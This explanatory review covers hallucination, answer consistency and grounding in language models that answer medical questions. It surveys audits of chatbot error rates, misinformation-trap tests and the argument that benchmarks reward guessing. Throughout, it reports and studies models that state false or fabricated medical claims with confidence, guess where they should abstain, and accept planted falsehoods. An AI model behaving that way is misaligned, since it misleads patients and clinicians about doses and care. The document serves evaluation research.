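# Hallucination and answer consistency in language models used for medical questions, and the effect of grounding

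## What do hallucination, consistency and grounding mean for a medical answer?

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models, and patients and clinicians ask them about symptoms, test results, drugs and doses. Most of the answers read well, but some contain medical hallucinations, which are plausible medical statements that are false or that no authoritative source supports. The answer may also change when someone asks the same question again, and consistency is how far it stays the same. Grounding means tying an answer to identified source text, in the hope of reducing errors and perhaps variation.

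The question of how much ibuprofen a healthy adult may take in a day without a doctor's advice can illustrate most of what these terms mean. The limit on American over-the-counter packs is 1,200 mg, or six 200 mg tablets. An answer of 2,400 mg would be wrong but plausible, because doctors prescribe that much for some conditions.

### How a model writes an answer

The model produces text one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model chooses each one from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. It uses all the text so far, including the question, to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats these steps with the longer text (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

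The simplest way to pick a token, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, is always to take the most probable one. The alternative is to draw one at random, with more probable tokens coming up more often. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the token's probability is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over the whole vocabulary.

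Suppose the answer so far reads "The most you should take in a day is", and only three continuations are at all likely. The scores in the table below are invented, and each figure counts as one token, though a real model might split it into several.

| Continuation | Score | Probability at T = 0.2 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 mg | 3 | 99.3% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
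| 2,400 mg | 2 | 0.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| 3,200 mg | 1 | under 0.01% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

At a temperature of 1, this model gives a wrong limit about one time in three. At 0.2, it does so less than one time in a hundred. But if the top two scores were swapped, so that 2,400 mg had the score of 3, the model would give the wrong limit more than 99 times in a hundred at the low temperature. Temperature affects how often the model picks the highest-scoring answer, but not whether that answer is correct, and no step in this loop looks up the limit.

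A token drawn early also affects the rest of the answer, because the model predicts each new token from the text so far. After "2,400 mg", for example, "twelve tablets" is a likely continuation.

A low temperature does not guarantee identical answers. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that the text of medical answers still varied substantially between runs at a temperature of 0.2. Hydari and Iqbal list several causes of variation other than random sampling: how a provider's computers batch requests, tiny differences in the arithmetic, a new version of the model, and changes in the documents that the system supplies with the question.

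### What counts as a medical hallucination

An answer usually contains many claims, each a single statement that someone could check, and each claim is either hallucinated or not. For example, an answer might give the right ibuprofen limit and then cite a clinical trial that never took place. Definitions differ on how much an error has to matter. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) counts incorrect, inconsistent or unsupported output as hallucination only where it could alter a clinical decision.

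Omissions, outdated advice and poor judgement are easily confused with hallucination. An answer that gives the 1,200 mg limit for ibuprofen but leaves out the warning for people with stomach ulcers has an omission, though every claim in it is true. Outdated advice comes from a real source that a newer version has replaced. A model may state every fact about ibuprofen correctly but show poor judgement by advising someone with black stools, a possible sign of bleeding in the gut, to wait a week before calling a doctor. Checking each fact might not catch that error.

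A model can also express uncertainty. It may abstain, by declining to answer or saying that the available information is insufficient, or it may offer a hedged guess. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that only confident errors should count as hallucinations, since a hedge, unlike a confident error, prompts the reader to check. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

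A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which faults were counted. In August 2026, Xu, Yang and colleagues, in *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, put 20 questions about pulmonary contusion, a bruise of the lung, to GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Doubao-Seed-2.1 with web search switched off. Physicians found 44 faults in the 60 answers: 23 omissions, 11 hallucinations, 6 pieces of outdated advice and 4 "output errors", meaning statements that contradict established knowledge. The study therefore reports 11 hallucinations, but a definition that covers false statements as well as unsupported ones would give 15. The categories in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* also include outdated claims, which brings the total to 21. *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists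 clinically consequential omission as a type of hallucination, and adding the omissions to the 15 false or unsupported statements could bring the count as high as 38.

### When an answer can be faithful and wrong

A claim is factual if it agrees with current medical knowledge, and faithful if it agrees with the text the model received, whether or not that text is right. Faithful claims are usually factual too, but when a guideline changes, a claim can be faithful to the old version and no longer factual.

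In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that grades preventive care, recommended daily low-dose aspirin for many people aged 50 to 59 whose risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years was at least 10%. In 2022 it withdrew that general recommendation and left the decision to the individual patient and doctor. If a model summarizes the 2016 document faithfully, the summary will contain advice that the panel no longer gives. If the model instead writes that the decision is an individual one, the claim will agree with the 2022 guideline but be unfaithful to the document it was given.

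*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which counts output as hallucination only if it conflicts with the model's input or training data. Under this definition, a model that repeats the 2016 advice because it learned from 2016 texts is wrong but not hallucinating. The distinction is useful to someone repairing a model, but less useful to a patient, who can't see the training data and needs to know whether the advice holds today. For medical answers, current authoritative sources are a more practical standard.

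### Grounding and the role of guidelines

A system grounds an answer when it gives the model identified source text, or uses such text to check what the model wrote. In the most common method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. A source is authoritative when an accountable body has reviewed its medical content. Examples include clinical guidelines, official drug labels and national health service pages.

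Guidelines make a convenient reference standard because their claims are specific enough to check. The aspirin recommendation has a grade showing how firmly the panel supported it, a numeric threshold (10% over ten years), and a date that lets a judge establish which version applied when the model answered. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, a study of answers about a disease of the hip bone, chose its guidelines and consensus statements beforehand and counted as hallucination any factual assertion that they contradicted or could not substantiate. A drawback of this method is that a true statement would also count as hallucination if the chosen sources did not cover it.

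### Two kinds of consistency

Repeatability is agreement between answers when someone asks the same system the identical question several times. Robustness to rewording is agreement when the wording or format of the question changes but the meaning does not, as when "How many ibuprofen can I take in 24 hours?" becomes "What's the daily limit for ibuprofen?" Many papers use "reproducibility" for something close to robustness to rewording. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* uses the word for consistency across any change of conditions.

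Answers agree here if they mean the same thing, so "no more than 1,200 mg" and "six 200 mg tablets at most" are the same answer. Two paragraphs that are identical except that the dose is 1,200 mg in one and 2,400 mg in the other are different answers, though a crude measure of textual similarity might barely detect the difference.

Rewording a question adds a source of variation, but it doesn't always make a model's answers less consistent than repeating the identical prompt does. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) used 15 base questions about H5N1 bird flu and software that scores similarity of meaning from 0 to 1. GPT-5 averaged 0.932 across repeats of an identical prompt and 0.962 across reformulations of the same question. For Gemini 3 Flash, the two scores were statistically indistinguishable. A study that reports only one of these measures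 therefore doesn't show what the other would be.

### Right or wrong, stable or unstable

Neither kind of consistency implies that an answer is correct. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviews 71 studies in which people judged models' health answers, and lists accuracy and consistency as separate indicators. The table shows the four combinations of the two when someone asks the ibuprofen question five times. "Right" means that the most frequent answer is right.

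| Case | Five answers | Effect on someone who asks once | Effect on someone who asks again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and stable | 1,200 mg every time | Learns the correct limit | Gains confidence, with good reason |
| Right but unstable | 1,200 mg three times, 2,400 mg twice | Has a two-in-five chance of a wrong limit | May see a conflict and doubt a correct answer |
| Wrong and unstable | 2,400 mg three times, 1,200 mg once, 3,200 mg once | Has a four-in-five chance of a wrong limit | Will probably see a conflict, and may go and read the packet |
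| Wrong and stable | 2,400 mg every time | Learns double the correct limit | Gains confidence in a wrong answer |

A wrong answer that stays the same is the worst kind for a reader, because asking again, the one check anybody can make without leaving the chat, seems to confirm it. Such answers are not rare in small models. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 2 on 200 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, with each question phrased five ways. The model picked the same wrong option all five times on 77 of them.

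*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) sorted repeated answers to 1,273 MedQA questions into all four cases, using the exam key to decide which answers were right. At a temperature of 0.3, the model Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B was stable and right on 66% of questions and stable and wrong on 23%. At 0.7, those shares fell to 47% and 13% because many more questions became unstable. As the invented scores would suggest, raising the temperature moved questions from stable to unstable but hardly changed average accuracy, which went from 71.7% to 70.1%. Both models are small and date from 2024, so these percentages don't show how the best current systems would perform.

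Whether an answer counts as stable also depends on how many rewordings of the question are tested. Kim and colleagues point out that an error that persists through every rewording tested so far may still disappear with the next one. In their experiments, about ten rewordings were enough to settle the classification of most questions.

### The dispute over the word

Many researchers dislike the term "hallucination" because in people it means a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, called for a more accurate metaphor. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, argues for "confabulation", the clinical term for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) objects that "confabulation" is also associated with mental illness and favours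 "fact fabrication".

The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer "bullshit" to "hallucination". They argue in the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* that a chatbot produces humanlike text without ever trying to represent the world, so it is working normally even when its answer is false. According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Gunkel and Coghlan reply that "bullshit" is itself anthropomorphic. That objection is hard to limit. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that even the verb in "ChatGPT says" can suggest an intentional speaker.

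A more practical drawback of "confabulation" is that researchers use it in opposite senses. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) uses it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so they can change when the question is asked again. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Kim and colleagues use the word only for errors that persist however the question is reworded, and call the changeable ones "semantic illusions". Readers therefore have to check a paper's definition to know whether asking the model again would have exposed the error.

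## How often do language models make unsupported medical statements, and of what kinds?

Published error rates for medical answers range from zero to more than 80%. Some of that spread comes from differences between models, but much of it arises because researchers ask different questions, count different faults and use different units.

### Seven kinds of error

Red-teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, a red-teaming paper from July 2026, divides medical errors into seven categories. The examples in the table are invented, except the last, which comes from the paper.

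| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| False or outdated medical fact | "A healthy adult can take 2,400 mg of ibuprofen a day without seeing a doctor." |
| Wrong, misrepresented or fabricated citation | The answer cites a trial of paracetamol as evidence about ibuprofen. |
| Faulty reasoning | "Ibuprofen reduces inflammation and an ulcer is inflamed, so ibuprofen will help it heal." |
| Neglected, distorted or fabricated context | The user mentions taking warfarin, a blood thinner, and the answer assumes she takes no other medicines. |
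| Harmful or unsafe recommendation | "If the pain hasn't gone after an hour, take another six tablets." |
| Failure to follow instructions | The user asks for pain relief without tablets, and the answer recommends ibuprofen tablets. |
| Other inaccuracies | The answer treats gender and biological sex as the same thing. |

One statement can belong to several categories. For example, the advice to take six more tablets is unsafe and also implies something false about the daily limit. The scheme covers more than medical hallucination, since unsafe advice can rest on true facts and an answer that ignores an instruction may be entirely accurate.

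Fifteen models with version dates between August 2024 and June 2025 answered 131 difficult prompts, and AI judges, one for each category, sorted the errors. False or outdated facts were the most common kind of error, appearing in 29% of answers from the nine proprietary models and 49% from the six open-source ones.

The seven models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering made more errors than the other eight in logic (26% of answers against 22%), context (20% against 15.6%) and citation (20% against 15.4%). The researchers attribute this to false premises early in the chain that carry through to the conclusion. The reasoning models gave unsafe recommendations in slightly fewer answers (12.2% against 14%) and followed instructions more reliably.

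Sorting errors by kind doesn't show how much each one matters. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) point out that a fabricated citation and a fabricated treatment protocol count equally towards a hallucination rate, though a clinician who acted on them would do very different things. They therefore also graded errors by severity in their audit of five models on 100 orthodontic questions, with separate tiers for clinical, operational and epistemic consequences.

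### Ordinary questions to public chatbots

One of the larger audits with human judges found an error in about one in eleven chatbot answers to plain questions that a patient might ask. In August 2025, Qin, Shao and colleagues (*Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems*, 2026) asked four chatbots 108 questions about heart failure. Two reviewers with training in cardiovascular surgery compared all 432 answers with the 2022 American heart failure guideline and other clinical evidence. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained at least one clinically meaningful statement that contradicted the guideline, lacked support, overgeneralized a finding or could mislead a patient.

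Forty answers (9.3%) met that definition: 6 from DeepSeek, 8 from ChatGPT, 10 from Copilot and 16 from Perplexity. The reviewers rated none of them high-severity, a class reserved for statements that could encourage unsafe action, delay emergency care or contradict core treatment. The reviewers judged the answers independently and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

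The ranking of the chatbots is less certain than the overall rate. DeepSeek's 5.6% has a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 11.6%, and only the differences between Perplexity and the two lowest scorers were statistically significant. Perplexity and Copilot searched the web by default, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek answered without searching, so web access alone evidently didn't guarantee fewer errors. The prompt asked for concise answers, which probably kept the rate down because short answers contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

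*Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, with about 24% of chatbots' health answers inaccurate. The figure was in the news in 2026, after Penn State announced the work that June in *Calling Doctor GPT*, but the answers date from the autumn of 2024. In a week-long university competition, 34 participants put 212 real or imagined health questions to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3 8B. Nine physicians divided the answers among themselves and scored each for validity from 0 to 5, with one physician per answer. The researchers counted answers scoring 3 ("average") or higher as accurate, and 76.2% met that threshold.

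That 24% is a poor estimate of how often a chatbot invents something. An answer with a low validity score may not contain a fabricated fact. Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote 140 of the 212 answers, so the average mostly reflects that one model. Its answers were accurate 73.6% of the time, compared with 84.6% for GPT-4o, which wrote only 26. The organizers also offered $1,000 for the submission with the highest harm ratings, which gave participants a reason to look for dangerous answers. About a third of all answers scored 3 or more for harm. Neurology, dermatology and internal medicine had the lowest typical validity scores.

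The most widely quoted figure, that half of chatbots' health answers are problematic, comes from an audit by Tiller and colleagues published in BMJ Open in April 2026. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the team asked each of five chatbots 50 questions in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all areas where misinformation is common. The team counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. The raters also assessed completeness and whether the answer presented unscientific claims as equal to scientific ones.

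Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The team wrote the questions to resemble common queries but also to push the chatbots towards bad advice, and acknowledged that this may have overstated the problem. Some of the examples in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) are questions many people might ask, such as "Does 5G cause cancer?" and "Which supplements are best for overall health?"

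The form of the question made a large difference. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. A chatbot asked about the best supplements, for example, may name several products even if the evidence supports none of them. Only two of the 250 answers were refusals, both from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments.

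All five models, which Hedrih lists as ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 2, date from 2024 or earlier. Sources disagree about how badly Grok, the worst performer, did. BMJ Group reports that 58% of its answers were highly problematic, but *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* gives 58% as the share with any problem, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. The second account fits better with the audit's finding that the chatbots did not differ significantly overall.

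Requests for personal medical advice have produced rates between those of the heart-failure audit and the BMJ Open audit. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that Draelos and colleagues judged 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's to be problematic. They called a much smaller share unsafe, from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama and GPT-4o.

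Comparisons with human experts conflict. Penn State describes the chatbots' error rate of more than 20% as roughly double that of human physicians. But in *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, 17.3% of experts' answers to questions about weight-loss surgery were incorrect, compared with 5.4% of answers from a group of older chatbots. That study also counted answers that lacked key information as incorrect, which would penalize a busy surgeon's brief reply. However, more than half of the experts' incorrect answers were potentially harmful or misleading, so brevity can't fully explain their error rate.

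### Questions tied to a textbook paragraph

People who judge answers to open questions have to decide which sources to check, and they may disagree about what the evidence supports. Tying each question to one passage of text can reduce these problems. In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) had the open-source model LLaMA-70B-Instruct write questions and answers from individual paragraphs of public-domain medical textbooks. Medically trained annotators then compared each question and answer with its source paragraph.

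Of the 5,543 question-and-answer pairs, 1,090 (19.7%) contained hallucinated content, even though the model was given the relevant paragraph. The annotators also gave 98.8% of the pairs the top score for relevance to general practice, so a reader without the paragraph would have had little reason to suspect those with hallucinations.

The definition covered irrelevant output and failures to follow the instructions as well as false or unsupported content, and the task was to write exam material rather than to answer a patient. Annotators corrected or disputed about 43% of the list questions and 32% of the multiple-choice questions, but only 10% to 13% of the pairs in each of the other formats. A list has to be complete as well as correct, and the wrong options in a multiple-choice question have to be wrong, so both formats leave more room for error.

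Colelough and colleagues then used the questions to test other models. The hallucination rate fell from 27.1% for a model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 9.3% for one with 70 billion. Larger models still had trouble with negation and complete lists. When asked which tuberculosis drug is *not* safe for someone who also has HIV, the 70-billion-parameter model wrongly ruled out isoniazid. When asked for all the contraindications to the diabetes drug metformin, six of eight models left out real ones or added unsupported ones.

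### Questions with traps

Some researchers build a falsehood into the question to see whether the model will accept it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, made 4,695 such tests from published case reports and HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted the falsehoods, and 60 physicians checked that they were plausible and in fact false.

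In one test conversation, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating. The original reply advised calling an ambulance, but the test replaces it with an altered version that attributes the symptoms to stress, and the user then asks how best to rest. To pass, the model has to contradict the altered reply and urge emergency care. Another test includes a report about a patient with cancer and asks for the tumour's "CRHI". No such index exists, so the model should reject the term.

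Each test has about four pass-or-fail criteria, and the hallucination rate is the share of criteria that a model fails. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rate, at 29.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 33.3%, DeepSeek-R1 38.8%, Llama 4 Scout 57.5% and Qwen3-235B 59.0%. Claude failed 16.5% of the criteria in conversations and 34.6% in case reports. In the conversations, most models failed on invented medical entities and sources.

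The 29.1% is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, some criteria concern omissions, so a model could fail them without stating anything false. The test with the invented tumour index, for example, also requires the answer to discuss kidney function. Second, the physicians checked the traps and the criteria, but the model DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers, including its own.

The 131 prompts in *Addressing benchmarking gaps* were also difficult, in this case because they came from a collection in which every prompt had already made GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 hallucinate. On average, the newer proprietary models hallucinated on 62.6% of the prompts and the newer open-source models on 72.5%, which works out to about 66.6% across all 15 models. The paper's abstract, however, gives a figure above 74%.

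The gap probably comes from a correction for errors by the AI judges. On 260 answers with known labels, the judges caught 83.2% of the hallucinated answers (their sensitivity) and passed about 81% of the sound ones (their specificity, worked out here from the reported accuracy). The standard correction for an imperfect test, which the paper applies in its statistics, is:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

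With the values above, this gives (0.666 + 0.806 − 1) / (0.832 + 0.806 − 1), or about 74%. Correcting for the judges' errors alone can therefore change a reported figure by more than seven percentage points. The correction assumes that the judges were as accurate on the 15 models' answers as on the labelled answers, many of which came from older models or were near-ideal answers vetted by physicians.

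### Questions containing an invented detail

The highest rates come from tests in which the user's text includes something made up. In 2025 Omar, Sorin and colleagues gave six models 300 short clinical cases, each containing one fabricated detail. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it repeated the detail or built on it, and the models' rates ranged from 50% to 82%. Adding a prompt that warned the models about inaccurate information lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%.

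Every case contained a falsehood, and a model could pass only by questioning or ignoring it, so these percentages don't mean that models make something up in most of their medical answers. In ordinary use, the overall rate would depend on how often people's questions contain false details, as happens when a patient misremembers the name of a test or copies a mistaken claim from a forum.

A larger study, by Omar and colleagues in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026, examined whether models accept medical misinformation from different kinds of text. The University of Nebraska Medical Center describes 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai, which led the work, mentions nine leading models and more than a million prompts in *Can Medical AI Lie?* According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the false claims came from social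 media and public forums, from real hospital discharge notes into which the researchers had inserted one false recommendation, and from 300 simulated cases that physicians had checked. Each claim appeared once in neutral wording and ten more times with a logical fallacy, such as circular reasoning or a slippery slope.

Errors in realistic discharge notes misled the models more often than errors in social media conversations, according to *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times. This is a concern for hospital use, because a system that summarizes patients' notes will regularly receive text in that style, and some of it will contain mistakes.

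### What OpenAI reports

A company that runs a chatbot can measure errors in its answers to users' actual questions, which outside researchers usually can't see. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) stated that more than 230 million people a week used ChatGPT for health and wellness questions. Automated monitors check the answers for possible factual errors, and the share of answers with at least one flagged issue fell by 71% over two months.

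OpenAI gave no starting rate, so the remaining rate is unknown. A fall of 71% could be from 10% of answers to 2.9%, or from 1% to 0.29%. The company puts its health traffic at billions of messages a week, and an error rate of one in a thousand would mean a million flawed answers per billion. A flagged issue is only a possible error, and OpenAI didn't report how many flags were correct or how many errors the monitors missed.

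In a comparison described in the same announcement, physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel compared them with answers from several models. Across 3,500 answers, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models on every quality it assessed, including accuracy. It also found fewer cases in which GPT-5.5 Instant missed a warning sign or failed to ask for necessary context. This is evidence that the answers were good by human standards, but it comes from the developer and doesn't include a rate of false statements.

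### Why a small error rate per claim becomes a large one per answer

A study can report the share of claims that are wrong or the share of answers that contain a wrong claim. The second figure is usually much larger. Suppose that 2% of a model's claims are wrong, that each answer contains 20 claims, and that errors are independent of each other. The chance that all 20 claims are right is 0.98^20, or about 0.67, so about 33% of answers contain at least one error.

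If a share p of claims is wrong and an answer has n independent claims, the share of answers with at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this share for some other values.

| Share of claims that are wrong | 5 claims per answer | 20 claims per answer | 40 claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 18.2% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 33.2% | 55.4% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 87.1% |

Real claims aren't independent, since one false statement can lead to others in the same answer, which concentrates errors in fewer answers. If 2% of claims are wrong and each answer has 20 claims, the share of answers with an error could range from 2%, if every claim in the flawed answers were wrong, to 40%, if no answer had more than one error. The 33% for independent claims is nearer the top of that range.

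The formula can also roughly convert a rate per answer into a rate per claim. If the answers in the heart-failure audit had about ten independent claims each, a rate of 9.3% per answer would correspond to roughly 1% of claims. In MHB, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 29.1% of criteria. With four criteria per test and independent failures, it would have failed at least one criterion in about three-quarters of the tests. The 29.1% and 9.3% figures are not directly comparable because the first is a share of criteria and the second is a share of answers.

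Counting flawed answers can hide a drop in the error rate if answers also get longer. If a new model halves the share of wrong claims from 2% to 1% but writes answers with 40 claims instead of 20, about 33% of its answers will contain an error, the same as before. The reader gets twice as much information with the same number of mistakes, which may well be an improvement.

### Other reasons why the rates differ

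The choice of questions probably matters as much as the unit. Qin and colleagues took their 108 questions from an earlier study of patient education and used them all unchanged. The red-teaming researchers kept only prompts that had already caused hallucinations. This selection is useful for finding weaknesses or comparing models that make few mistakes on easy questions, but the resulting percentage can't be used to estimate everyday risk.

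Studies also define hallucination differently. In the lung-injury study by Xu, Yang and colleagues, the same 60 answers contain between 11 and 38 hallucinations, depending on which faults are counted. For its main result, the BMJ Open audit counts "problematic" answers rather than hallucinations, and includes incomplete and falsely balanced answers as well as false ones.

AI judges don't always agree with human judges, or with one another, about which answers contain hallucinations. In the red-teaming paper, a set of judges that ran on OpenAI's models agreed fairly well with physicians, with a kappa of 0.64, but a set that ran on Anthropic's Claude models reached only 0.37. The same two model families agreed closely on privacy violations, so the difficulty seems to lie in judging medical facts.

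HealthBench scores, which developers often report, measure how well answers meet set criteria, not how often models hallucinate. Each conversation comes with a list of things an answer should do, such as telling the user to go to an emergency department, and faults it should avoid. The score is the points an answer earns as a share of the points available for the good features. On a subset of 192 conversations, the red-teaming researchers found that OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 42%. This doesn't mean that 58% of its answers contained false statements, because an answer loses points for leaving out a referral even if everything in it is true, and it may lose nothing for a false claim that no criterion covers.

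Published results can also be about older models than their dates suggest. The BMJ Open audit appeared in April 2026 but included ChatGPT 3.5, a version from November 2022. Penn State's figure was made public about a year and a half after the competition. The models in both results have since had several successors.

### The trend in newer models

Small independent audits of 2026 models still find errors, and error rates differ widely between chatbots. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, published in November 2026, tested four chatbots on 11 questions about injuries to a cartilage structure in the wrist. Eight of the 44 answers (18.2%) contained at least one inaccurate or misleading statement. Four of those answers came from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none. No answer met the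 study's criterion for potentially harmful advice.

ChatGPT's 11 answers without an error are too few to show that it has improved since August 2025, when 7.4% of its heart-failure answers contained a hallucination. At that rate, a chatbot would answer 11 questions without an error about 43% of the time. Gemini's four errors in 11 answers are almost as uninformative, since they are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 65%. Perplexity was the worst of the four chatbots on heart failure but among the best on wrist injuries, which may reflect a better model, an easier subject or chance.

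The lung-injury study, which included GPT-5.6, still found 11 hallucinations, or nearly one for every five answers. That is no lower than the rate in the heart-failure study a year earlier, although the two studies differed in their subjects, judges and definitions.

The strongest evidence of improvement is therefore the 71% fall reported by OpenAI, which comes from far more questions than any outside audit and compares the same service over a short period. It fits with the gains from larger models in the textbook test, and a developer that continuously measures its errors has the means to reduce them. But OpenAI produced the figure itself and has not published a baseline. An independent test would ask successive versions of a chatbot the same few hundred ordinary questions and have the same physicians judge the answers without knowing which version wrote them. With 500 questions for each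 version, a fall in errors from 9% of answers to 3% would be easy to distinguish from chance.

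## Why do models state unsupported claims with confidence?

A model that has no reliable information about a drug's dose often gives a precise figure instead of saying it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace this to two stages of development. Learning to predict text leaves errors on facts that are rare in the training data, and the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and their argument is about language models in general.

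### Why rare facts cause errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that the first stage, called pretraining, leads to false statements even if everything in the training text is true.

Their proof compares writing an answer with the simpler task of judging whether an answer is valid. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible falsehoods chosen at random. The model "accepts" a statement if it assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. Then, approximately:

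rate of false statements written ≥ 2 × rate of statements misjudged

A model that can't separate true statements from false ones gives some probability to the false ones, so it will write some of them. The full inequality subtracts two terms. One is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, and the other is small when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.

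Models rarely misjudge spelling because it follows patterns, but a person's birthday doesn't follow from anything else, so a model that has never seen the date can't distinguish it from the 364 wrong ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, derived a simpler rule for arbitrary facts like this. The hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The rule builds on Alan Turing's method of using the things that appear once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. If a fifth of the birthdays in a collection appear only once, about a fifth of those in further text of the same kind will be new to the model, and it will get nearly all of them wrong.

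The exact version of the rule gives a lower minimum error rate. With a million training examples, the corrections subtract about 12 percentage points, so a 20% share of facts seen once guarantees an error rate of only 8%. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a drug is safe in pregnancy, the rule guarantees no minimum because there is only one wrong answer. It also explains fabricated citations poorly, since most publications are mentioned in several places. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in Nature, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that neural networks simply store titles less reliably than databases do. They add that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between hallucination and facts seen once.

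The proof applies to models straight after pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The remaining question is why later training doesn't teach models to abstain more often.

### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a model that guesses has an advantage over one that abstains.

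Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might still score lower than a moderately helpful answer containing hallucinations.

The remedy they favour is an old one from human exams, which is to deduct points for wrong answers. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t). The average score for answering is then:

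p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the average score is 4p − 3. (The 2025 preprint prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the Nature version.)

| Chance that the answer is right | Average score without a penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
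|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −2 | Abstain |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

The right confidence threshold depends on the harm an error could do. For a child's dose of a dangerous drug, 0.99 might be sensible, which means a penalty of 99 points for a wrong answer. Because people would disagree about the harm, Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, which states the marking rule in each question so that a model can adjust how often it guesses.

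### How well the evidence supports the argument

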